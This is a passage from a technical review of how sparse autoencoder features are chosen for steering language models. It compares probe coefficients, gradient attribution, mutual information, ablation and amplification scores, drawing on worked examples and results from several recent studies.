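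The gap between the probe's prediction and the attribution splits exactly into three terms:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The paper gives a small example of each, in which the other two terms are zero.

| Term | Activation | Output | Edit | Probe predicts | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual, $s$ | −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable, $c$ | Two equal coordinates | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
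| Edit–gradient covariance, $e$ | 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The Stein residual is the difference between the slope across prompts and the average of the slopes at each prompt. In the first example, the outputs at −1 and 1 are −1 and 1, so the fitted line has a slope of 1. The curve itself has a slope of 3 at both points. The residual is zero if the model's response is linear or if the activations follow a normal distribution. Activations built from sparse features are unlikely to be normally distributed.

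The omitted-variable term arises when something else changes along with the feature. In the second example, the two coordinates are always equal in natural data, and the output equals the second one. A probe fitted to the first coordinate is therefore perfectly accurate on that data, and it predicts that adding 1 to the first coordinate will raise the output by 1. But this edit leaves the second coordinate unchanged, so the output doesn't change. Because the response is linear, the true effect is zero for an edit of any size.

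Feature splitting can create this situation in an SAE. If two features for praise are always active together and later layers use only one of them, steering the other will not produce the effect that a probe fitted to it predicts. Such overlap appears to be common. Guo and colleagues estimated each candidate feature's variance inflation factor, which equals 1 when the component along the feature's direction varies independently of everything at right angles to it. The median was between 78 and 142 in the four models.

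The edit–gradient covariance matters for ablation, where the size of the edit depends on the prompt, but it is zero for a push of fixed size. In the third example, when the activation is 0, the slope is 0 and ablation changes nothing. When the activation is 2, the slope is 1 and ablation lowers the activation by 2. The first-order effects are therefore 0 and −2, which average −1. Multiplying the average edit, −1, by the average slope, 0.5, gives only −0.5 because it omits the covariance. Averaging activations and gradients separately before multiplying them causes the same error. In the experiments, correcting this error reversed the sign of the estimate for 4 to 26 percent of the candidates, depending on the model.

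In the third example, setting the activation to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 in half of the cases and does nothing in the other half, for an average change of −0.5. The probe predicts this average exactly, while the attribution is twice as large as the actual effect. The identity measures the difference between the probe's prediction and the first-order effect, so a gap doesn't always mean that the probe is wrong about the full edit.

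### Filters and patterns

The omitted-variable term has a precedent in brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned against treating a classifier's weights as a map of where a signal is. Suppose one channel records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. The two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second channel contains none of the brain signal. In another of their examples, a channel with no information about the class gets twice the weight of the channel that has it. A surgeon who used these weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

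Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector $w$ an extraction filter, and distinguish it from the activation pattern $a$, which gives the strength of the signal in each channel. For a classifier with a single output $\hat{s} = w\cdot x$, and with $\Sigma_x$ the covariance matrix of the channels,

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w = \mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat{s})$$

In the heartbeat example, if the signal and the heartbeat are uncorrelated, this gives a pattern proportional to (1, 0), which correctly assigns the signal to the first channel. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls channels like the second suppressor variables. For a single classifier, the filter and the pattern generally point in the same direction only if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

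A probe's prediction depends on the pattern, but steering changes the activation only along the direction of the edit. In the two-coordinate example, the probe's weights are (1, 0) and its pattern is (1, 1), because the second coordinate always rises with the first. Moving both coordinates by 1 would raise the output by 1, but the edit, (1, 0), moves only the first. The omitted-variable term is the first-order effect of the part of the pattern that the edit leaves out.

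In AxBench, difference-in-means vectors and linear probes detected concepts about equally well, but the difference-in-means vectors steered more than twice as well. The distinction between patterns and filters may help explain this result. A linear probe's weight vector is a filter, while a difference-in-means vector is a pattern, because for two classes the difference between the class means is proportional to the covariance between the activation and the label.

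Even a correct pattern shows only where information is present, and the model may not use it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) distinguish representing information from using it when they specify what a model should learn. For instance, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it.

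### The size of the gap in four models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on eleven tasks, including naming capitals and occupations, giving antonyms, working out who received an object in a story, and simple arithmetic. Each model had an SAE at one layer. They measured the log probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations within each task. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and a separate 1,755 to evaluate them.

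Most candidates came from FDFI, an observational method that measures how much each feature helps predict the output while accounting for correlations between features. The table gives the median ratio of attribution to probe coefficient for these candidates under a push of fixed size. It then compares the predicted and measured effects of zero-ablating one feature at a time.

| Model | Attribution as a share of the coefficient | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with effect, gradient | Correlation with effect, probe |
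|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

Sampling noise doesn't explain the small ratios. If each coefficient had differed from its attribution only by noise, the median ratio would have been between 7 and 23 percent. None of 20,000 simulations for any model gave a median as low as the observed one.

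If every feature's coefficient were 30 times too large, the ranking of features would not change. Sign errors are more serious because they lead a researcher to steer a feature in the wrong direction. The coefficient and attribution had opposite signs for 27 of the 141 candidates for which both clearly differed from zero.

The probe's success rates of 17 to 35 percent for ablation look worse than guessing partly because they count a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. The probe used only the final token, while the ablation applied at every token after the first. If a feature is never active at the final token, the probe predicts no change, whatever the feature does earlier in the prompt. This happened for 39 to 53 percent of the candidates in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models. Much of the comparison therefore shows only that the probe was fitted at the wrong position.

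Fitting probes to averages over all prompt positions almost eliminated these zero predictions, but it did not make the probes accurate. Their predictions had the opposite sign to the attribution in just over half of the cases in Gemma-2-9B and about a sixth in Llama-3.1-8B. They also still overestimated the size of the attribution.

Guo and colleagues also took the ten active features with the largest coefficients for each task and pushed them slightly in both directions. The attribution was closer to the measured response than the coefficient was for all 380 combinations of feature and task. But the pushes typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1 percent of its value. With changes that small, a correctly computed gradient has to match the measured slope, so this result is mainly a check on the calculation.

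### Choosing features by attribution

Larger pushes give a better test of whether attribution helps to choose features. For 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked which score ranked first the FDFI candidate with the largest steering response, measured as the change in output per unit of push. Random guessing would pick the right feature in about 3.3 of the 28 combinations.

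| Size of push | FDFI | Probe coefficient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| One maximum activation | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Two maximum activations | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Five maximum activations | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The observational scores did no better than chance at any steering strength, while attribution was excellent at small strengths and barely better than chance at the largest. The test is somewhat unfair to FDFI because every candidate had already passed FDFI's threshold. A score can separate useful features from useless ones across a whole dictionary even if it cannot rank the highest-scoring ones.

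The comparison of feature sets instead starts from all the active features. Guo and colleagues divided each task's evaluation prompts into five parts, used four parts to select up to ten features, and ablated the selected features together on the fifth. The FDFI sets, however, were selected using the original selection prompts. The table shows how much larger the average effect was for sets chosen by attribution, in standard deviations of the log probability. The intervals allow for variation between tasks.

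| Rule compared with attribution | Average advantage of attribution | 95% interval | Attribution's effect larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.95 | 0.29 to 2.15 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 0.28 to 2.12 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference in means | 0.72 | 0.06 to 1.80 | 24 of 28 |
| Probe coefficient | 1.06 | 0.37 to 2.30 | 28 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.49 | −0.18 to 1.44 | 23 of 28 |

These averages mostly reflect the results for Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-2B, sets chosen by difference in means did as well as those chosen by attribution, and FDFI sets did better. Attribution's advantage over difference in means is also no longer significant after correction for the five comparisons. Difference in means may have done better than correlation because it favours features with large activations, which ablation changes most.

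Part of attribution's advantage probably comes from how the sets were built. The attribution rule chose the set with the largest predicted total effect, so its features tended to change the output in the same direction. The other rules ranked features by the size of their scores and ignored the sign, so some effects within a set could cancel. A fairer comparison would use signed scores for every rule.

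Ablating the sets chosen by probe coefficient had almost no effect, apparently because their features were rarely active on the held-out prompts. Ablation cannot show what such features would do if amplified. The edits in these sets were also the smallest, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. The sets chosen by attribution still had larger effects relative to edit size than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in every model.

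### Strong pushes and short answers

The first-order estimate gets worse as the push grows, because the second-order term grows with the square of the push. Zhang and Wang turn this into a reliability score that a researcher can compute before running the intervention. For a push of $\varepsilon$ along $d$, with $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, it is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\varepsilon\,|d^{\top}Hd|}{2\,|\nabla F\cdot d|}$$

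A value near 1 means that the leading omitted term is about as large as the estimate. Since $\tilde R$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$, a feature with a low $\tilde R$ of 0.2 when $\varepsilon$ is one maximum activation has an $\tilde R$ of 1 when $\varepsilon$ is five times as large. Zhang and Wang suggest splitting a large edit into $K$ smaller steps and applying a second-order correction at each, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$.

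Guo and colleagues found a similar limit. At one maximum activation, the measured response differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 4 to 24 percent of the FDFI candidates. At five maximum activations, the share rose to between 65 and 74 percent.

Even these figures may be optimistic for ordinary steering. Guo and colleagues measured each response by pushing the feature in both directions and taking half the difference between the two outputs. The second-order term is the same for both pushes, so it cancels, but it remains in full when someone steers in only one direction.

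Adding up single-feature estimates can also fail to predict the effect of ablating a set of features. On the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the summed estimates predicted that ablating one set of ten features in Gemma-2-9B would make "Italian" more likely by 0.32 standard deviations, but the ablation made it slightly less likely.

Every output in the study is a short, fixed answer. A larger effect on the answer's log probability shows that a feature matters for that answer, but it doesn't show that the feature is specific to the task or that steering it would produce fluent text. No one graded any steered text, so the experiments don't show whether features chosen by attribution would do better on a benchmark such as AxBench.

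### When an observational score can still rank well

A score can rank features correctly without predicting the size of any effect. The ranking will be correct if the three error terms are small or grow in proportion to the effect. This is more likely if the researcher records activations at the tokens where the edit will apply and takes the size of the edit into account.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report a case in which observational information worked well for choosing features. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, then ablated SAE features at the last token of the prompt. They started from a probe for whether a statement is true and compared several ways of choosing 16 features.

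| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Activation and alignment with the probe combined | 17.6% |
| Highly ranked on both alignment and gradient | 12.1% |
| Alignment with the probe alone | 6.1% |
| Gradient of the model's output alone | 5.4% |
| At random | 0.8% |

The best feature set came from a mask trained to reproduce the probe's output from as few features as possible. This training used recorded activations and the probe, but no gradients of the model's answer and no interventions. Intervening on these features had almost as much effect as removing the probe's entire direction, which changed 18.1 percent of the answers.

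Alignment alone did badly because it doesn't account for whether a feature is active, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. The gradient-only ranking has the same flaw, because it measures how sensitive the answer is to a feature but not how much ablation would change the feature's activation. Attribution multiplies these two quantities. Tiwari and colleagues did not test that product, so their result is not evidence against attribution.

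The mask also worked because the model used the probe's direction, as the effect of removing that direction shows. With a probe for something the model represents but doesn't use, the same procedure would reconstruct the probe's output just as accurately, but the features it chose would have no effect. A researcher can first check whether the model uses the direction by removing or adding the whole direction, which takes only a few runs of the model.

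Researchers can check a ranking directly by sampling perhaps 100 features from across its full range, applying the intended edit to each at the intended strength, and correlating the scores with the measured effects. Sampling only from the top would repeat the problem with the FDFI candidates, which had already passed a threshold on the score being tested. A good correlation would justify using the observational score for the rest of the dictionary. The check would need repeating for a new model, layer or attribute, because the non-identification result rules out any general guarantee.

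## Which features each criterion picks and which picks steer best

The scores described so far can lead a researcher to choose different features, even when computed from the same data. An invented example with five features shows how much the choices can differ. Tests on real models give some evidence about which choices steer best.

### Five features and five rankings

Suppose half the texts in a very large dataset are happy, and each of five SAE features is either active or inactive in each text. Features A and B are active in the same texts, 80 percent of the happy ones and 20 percent of the others. C is active in 10 percent of the happy texts and 0.01 percent of the others, and D is active in 65 percent of the happy texts and 35 percent of the others. E is never active in this dataset, but increasing its activation makes the model write happy words.

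These frequencies are enough to compute the observational scores. The interventional scores depend on what the features do, so the example stipulates their effects on the log odds of a happy word. Adding a standard amount of A, B, C, D or E raises the log odds by 0.1, 1.0, 3.0, 0.8 or 2.0 respectively. Removing a feature where it is active lowers the log odds by the same number. The ablation column gives the average drop over all happy texts, which is this number multiplied by the fraction of happy texts where the feature is active. The mRMR column assumes that the method has already chosen A and that C and D are independent of A within each class.

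| Feature | Symmetric KL | Mutual information | mRMR after A | Ablation | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.66 | 0.193 | – | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.66 | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| D | 0.37 | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Symmetric KL ranks C above D, and mutual information does the reverse, because C gives near-certain evidence on 5 percent of texts and D gives weak evidence on half of all texts.

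With only 200 texts in each class, C would probably be active in about 20 happy texts and no others, so whether C or D ranks higher under symmetric KL would depend on the smoothing. Adding 0.5 to every count puts C just ahead of D (0.38 to 0.37), but adding 1 puts D ahead (0.36 to 0.31).

mRMR rejects B as a copy of A and takes D next, then C. Its fourth choice would be E, which beats B by zero to −0.05 but ties with every useless dead feature in the dictionary. Of the five criteria, only amplification gives any reason to prefer E to those features.

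If a researcher keeps three features, each criterion selects a different set. The last column gives the sum of the effects of pushing all three by the standard amount.

| Criterion | Top three | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric KL | A, B, C | 4.1 |
| Mutual information | A, B, D | 1.9 |
| mRMR | A, D, C | 3.9 |
| Ablation | B, D, C | 4.8 |
| Amplification | C, E, B | 6.0 |

Amplification wins by construction, since its score is the effect being added up. The order of the others depends on the invented effects. If C raised the log odds by 0.3 instead of 3.0, the set chosen by mutual information would beat the one chosen by symmetric KL, 1.9 to 1.4. mRMR does worse than ablation here only because it kept A instead of B. These two features have identical activations in the recorded data, so no observational score could choose between them better than chance. With B, mRMR would have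 chosen the same three features as ablation.

### Four observational scores compared

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of observational scores on real models. They tested the difference in mean activation, the difference in frequency, the intersection of those two rankings (STA), and mutual information, building the steering vector the same way for each score. On Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, they steered layer 14 and averaged the results over five random seeds. They later added the larger Gemma-3-12B.

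The table gives success rates in percent, with the best score for each task in bold. For knowledge conflicts, success means answering from the document. For sentiment, a language model rated how positive the text was, and for detoxification, an automatic classifier judged whether the text was toxic.

| Model and task | No steering | Mean difference | Frequency difference | Both (STA) | Mutual information |
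|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 68.5 | 68.9 | **70.0** | 69.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 59.7 | 47.4 | 45.1 | **65.6** |
| Llama-2-7B, detoxification | 62.8 | **80.8** | 73.1 | 72.3 | 76.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 58.5 | 58.9 | 58.9 | **59.8** |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 46.9 | 47.6 | **50.0** | 44.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, detoxification | 62.5 | **73.8** | 72.9 | 73.7 | 71.3 |
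| Gemma-3-12B, knowledge conflicts | – | **63.0** | 62.5 | 62.7 | 61.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, sentiment | – | 60.8 | 59.2 | 56.7 | **67.2** |
| Gemma-3-12B, detoxification | – | 71.0 | 73.6 | 70.9 | **75.2** |

No score is best in all nine rows. Mutual information comes first in four and last in three, while frequency difference is never first or last. Averaged over all nine rows, mutual information leads mean difference by 65.7 to 64.8 percent, but without the sentiment rows for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B, mean difference is slightly ahead.

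The choice of score matters much more for some tasks than for others. On knowledge conflicts, the best and worst scores differ by at most 1.7 points, and in Llama-2-7B the results for a single score varied by about twice that between seeds. On sentiment in the same model, the gap is 20 points and the variation between seeds is only about 1 point. Mutual information led on sentiment, and its text was also rated more fluent than mean difference's (4.26 against 3.98, with 4.43 for unsteered text), so its lead doesn't come from damaging the text.

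The shared formula for the steering vector may explain some of the ties. It weights features by average activation, so a few strong features can make up most of the vector, whichever score is used to choose the rest. The number of features, however, varied by score. Liu and colleagues used the set size that had worked best for each one, except that for mean difference on detoxification in Llama-2-7B they used only 100 features, because larger sets damaged the text.

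Selecting features did not always help. On knowledge conflicts in Gemma-2-2B, steering with the difference between the two classes' average activations, without an SAE, succeeded 60.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than steering with features picked by any of the four scores. It did worse than all four in the other five tests on the two smaller models, though on Llama-2-7B sentiment it trailed STA by only 0.2 points.

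The ranking of the scores can also change within one model and task. In a separate table for detoxification in Gemma-2-2B, the same four scores have success rates of 66.5 to 70.4 percent, and mutual information ranks first instead of last. The cause might be a different set size or a labelling error, since another of the paper's tables is labelled Gemma-2-2B but contains the figures for Llama-2-7B. Either way, gaps of two or three points in this comparison are weak grounds for preferring one score.

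### How much depends on the editing rule

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* also compared STA with SPARE, which selects features by mutual information. Across six combinations of model and dataset, SPARE gave the document's answer 8 to 38 percentage points more often than STA did, averaging about 20 points more. On Gemma-2-9B with NQ-Swap, for example, SPARE gave the document's answer 69.5 percent of the time and STA 31.7 percent.

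Liu and colleagues tested the same kind of task, partly with the same questions, and found that the two scores performed within 1.4 points of each other on all three models. The studies used different models and prompts, so they don't contradict each other directly. STA and SPARE are complete steering methods, each with its own way of editing the activations, whereas Liu and colleagues took only the scores from them and used the same editing rule for both. Most of the 20-point gap probably came from something other than the choice of score, so published comparisons between complete steering methods may be weak evidence about the scores those methods use.

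### Larger sets and partly random sets

Steering did not keep improving under any of the four scores as Liu and colleagues enlarged the set of features. On detoxification, taking ten times as many features as usual lowered success for all four, by 1.4 to 3.3 points. If a high score reliably indicated a useful feature, the added features should at worst have helped less than the first ones.

They conclude that features further down the list have little effect or a harmful one. Some of the decline could also come from steering too strongly, since adding more directions usually makes the steering vector longer.

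The partly random sets that sometimes beat the original top 100 shared about 75 features with it. Each kept the top 50, and on average half of the 50 random features would have been in the top 100 anyway. If rank carried no information in the range the random features were drawn from, around half of these sets should beat the original, so the share that won is more informative than the fact that some did. Because every set kept the top 50, the test gives no reason to doubt that those features are better than ones chosen at random from the whole dictionary.

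### Steering with one highly ranked feature at a time

Steering with one feature at a time shows how many of the highest-ranked features have any effect. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how models represent negation in several languages, ranked features by the difference in their mean activation between negated and affirmative English sentences. Steering with the top ten features in a layer added or removed negation in only three layers of Gemma-3-4B, five of Qwen3.5-9B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. A steering vector made without an SAE worked more evenly across the early and middle layers.

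The researchers then steered each of the top ten features individually in those effective layers. Only a small fraction gave strong control over negation. They kept the best feature from each model for later tests, so they used intervention to make the final choice but not the shortlist.

The Key Path study found the same pattern with mutual information. Most of the selected features had little steering effect, and a few steered better than the whole set. The study partly explains this by the features' effects on attention heads, the parts of a model that copy information from earlier tokens. The best feature made most heads in a later layer attend more to the document's answer. Another feature, also associated with answering from the document, had high mutual information but a weak steering effect. It increased this attention less and reduced it in more of the heads.

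A feature can also respond to an attribute but have no measurable effect on it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) asked AI agents to do research on SAEs, and one task was to find a feature for Portuguese in a Gemma model. Three agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, found the same feature as a human expert, and steering with it switched the model's replies to fluent Portuguese. Four other agents submitted features whose activations correlated with Portuguese, but steering with those features produced no Portuguese in reply to any of six instructions, such as explaining gravity or writing a poem.

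The proportion of useful features can vary widely between layers of one model. Khan and colleagues steered only features that had passed a frequency filter and a lenient check on their output effect, which required the absolute changes in next-token probability to add up to at least 0.01. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 2.7 percent of these features failed to raise the refusal rate by ten points at any strength tested, compared with 46 percent at layer 36. A score's success rate in one layer is therefore a poor guide to its success rate in another.

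### Steering with features ranked by ablation

Choosing features by their measured effects excludes those that activate without affecting the output, but it doesn't guarantee good steering. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) ranked features by the measured effect of ablating them and found that steering with the highest-ranked ones didn't help.

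Their aim was to improve accuracy and calibration on multiple-choice questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70 percent of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 70 percent. Expected calibration error groups the answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The procedure was as follows:

1. Shortlist 300 features using their activation and their correlation with how much the model underestimates the right option or overestimates a wrong one.
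2. Ablate each feature separately and record the changes in accuracy and calibration error.
3. Keep the features whose removal made either measure worse. Weight each by how much worse, and scale the weights $w_j$ to add up to 1.
4. Strengthen these features wherever they are already active. Leaving out a rescaling of the coordinates, the edit is

$$h' = h + \gamma\sum_{j\in S} w_j z_j d_j$$

Removing a single feature changed almost nothing. The average change in calibration error was 0.0125 percentage points, and the changes for the middle half of the features were between −0.005 and 0.028. Steering with the top 50 to 300 features improved neither accuracy nor calibration error and often made both worse. With 128 features, accuracy fell by 0.12 points and calibration error rose by 0.14.

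Miao and colleagues conclude that information about correctness is spread over many features and that no small set controls it, but their procedure leaves other explanations open. With effects this small, the ranking is probably mostly noise, and the top features may have ranked high by chance. The edit may also have been very weak. If 128 features have equal weights, setting $\gamma$ to 1 increases each one's contribution by less than 1 percent. Finally, every candidate had already passed an observational filter, which would have excluded a feature like E in the invented example. The edit could not have switched such a feature on either, because it multiplies each feature by its current activation.

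The paper contrasts this failure with the success of its own method, which raised accuracy on the MMLU exam questions from 50.8 to 54.0 percent in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. That method trains a small network to predict from the model's activations how wrong each option's probability is, then corrects the probabilities directly and leaves the activations unchanged. Its success shows that the activations contain information about the right answer, but not that choosing better features, or changing the activations in any other way, would make the model use that information.

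Miao and colleagues also ran CorrSteer, which selects features by their correlation with success, on the same DeepSeek model. Accuracy on the exam questions stayed at 51.0 percent, and calibration error fell only from 22.12 to 22.01 percent. Cho and colleagues had reported a gain of about three points on this benchmark with Gemma-2-2B, much of which could have come from answering in the right format. Miao and colleagues compared the probabilities of the listed options, so a badly formatted reply could not lower accuracy. Their result is consistent with the formatting explanation, though the change of model could also explain why they found no gain.

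### Selected features against random ones

A test of selected features also needs to compare them with random active features. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, using eight multiple-choice datasets and Gemma 3 models of 1 and 4 billion parameters.

They began with linear models that use feature activations to predict whether an answer will be wrong or uncertain, and ranked features by their weights in these models. They then tried to exclude features that follow the format of the question. For each feature, they measured how much its activation depended on the letter of the correct option, the prompt template, the order of the options, and the topic or length of the text. They rejected any feature above the 80th percentile on any of these four measures. This and some further filters reduced 81,304 candidates to 2,205,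 and they kept the best 300. Finally, they checked whether each feature's decoder direction pointed towards the correct letter or the strongest wrong one, which left 55 features.

They edited one feature at a time, setting it to zero, setting it to its mean, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. They measured the change in the margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its raw score for the highest-scoring wrong letter. The last two columns show how many edits turned a wrong answer into a right one and how many turned a right answer into a wrong one.

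| Features and position | Edits | Average size of change | Average signed change | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, question | 21,110 | 0.158 | +0.002 | 16 | 17 |
| Random, question | 15,150 | 0.135 | −0.001 | 1 | 9 |
| Selected, options | 20,170 | 0.216 | −0.005 | 19 | 19 |
| Random, options | 13,395 | 0.159 | −0.004 | 7 | 4 |
| Selected, last token | 2,500 | 0.154 | +0.016 | 2 | 9 |
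| Random, last token | 9,950 | 0.237 | +0.007 | 18 | 22 |

On the tokens of the question and the options, the selected features moved the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random features. They also corrected a larger share of the wrong answers, 0.189 percent against 0.058 percent. Both differences were statistically significant, but the second is tiny. The selected features' 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations of feature and prompt, and the same features turned 36 right answers wrong. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for the size of the edits and other differences in context, the selected features clearly moved the margin more than random ones only on the option tokens.

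The signed averages are near zero partly because the design removes and raises every feature regardless of which answer it favours. A separate check gives stronger evidence against the selection method. When the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options without changing the meaning, the direction of the selected features' effects was not clearly more consistent than that of random features. The method had found features with some influence on the answer, but a steering vector must also push the answer in the same direction from one prompt to the next.

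At the last token, the selected features did worse than random ones, possibly because of the format filter. The model prepares to write a letter at that token, and the filter removes features connected with letters and templates, which could be the ones with the most influence there.

Results for another method support this explanation. HalluSAE, which the researchers adapted for comparison, chooses features at the last token by how strongly their directions promote one answer letter over another, then trains a classifier on them to predict errors. Its features moved the margin by 1.76 on average, 11 times as much as the selected features did, but 3,650 edits corrected 5 answers and spoiled 9. Of the features its classifier used, 95.5 percent failed the format filter in every setting. However, the filter is strict enough that an ordinary feature would fail it 59 percent of the time in a given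 setting if the four percentiles were unrelated. HalluSAE's features were also active on more than half of the prompts, compared with about 0.1 percent for the selected and random features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

The same comparison shows why accurate prediction is weak evidence for a particular set of features. HalluSAE's classifier separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.775, while classifiers trained on 100 random active features reached 0.761.

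### The criteria side by side

None of these studies compares symmetric KL, mutual information, a redundancy penalty and a measured intervention under one protocol. Guo and colleagues come closest. They compared attribution with five observational scores, but they judged the sets by ablation and left out the other three criteria. Liu and colleagues tested only observational scores, and Wang and colleagues tested only two amplification scores. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* covers probe weights and explanations of a probe, and Morise covers a gradient of Jensen–Shannon divergence and a standardised difference in means.

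Their results can't safely be combined into one ranking because they measure different outcomes. Attribution beat difference in means, on average, at finding features whose removal changes a short answer. Mutual information beat difference in means at making Llama-2-7B write positive text. These results don't show that attribution would beat either method at producing positive text.

In the table, a run is one pass of a text or prompt through the model. The last column covers only evidence about steering, so it may show little evidence for a score that is well supported as a predictor of labels.

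| Criterion | Data needed | Cost | Features it favours | Evidence for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric KL | Activations on labelled texts | One run per text | Nearly exclusive to one class, even if rare | Very weak: part of one steering method, with no controlled test against other scores |
| Mean or frequency difference | Activations on labelled texts | One run per text | Frequent in one class and, for mean difference, strong | Moderate: better than no steering in all six tests that included it, but many single features do little |
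| Mutual information | Activations on labelled texts | One run per text | Informative about many texts, in any direction | Moderate: best in four of nine tests and worst in three |
| Correlation or probe weights | Activations and an outcome or label | One run per text, plus fitting | Linearly related to the outcome | Mixed: gains on some tasks, partly from answer format |
| mRMR | Activations on labelled texts | No extra runs, but millions of pairwise estimates | Informative and unlike those already chosen | None |
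| Ablation | Prompts where the feature is active, and an output measure | One run per feature and prompt | Used by the model, with no substitute | Good for removing a behaviour, poor in the one test of strengthening the top features |
| Attribution | The same, plus gradients | One forward and one backward pass per prompt | Active where the output is sensitive to them | Good for small pushes and short answers, untested on graded text |
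| Amplification, next token | One neutral prompt | One run per feature | Promote particular words | Moderate: identifies concepts that will steer well, but misses behaviours without typical words |
| Amplification, graded text | Development prompts and a grader | 70 replies per feature with 14 strengths and five prompts | Produce the attribute in fluent text | Most direct, because the score is a small version of the outcome, but rarely tried on more than a shortlist |
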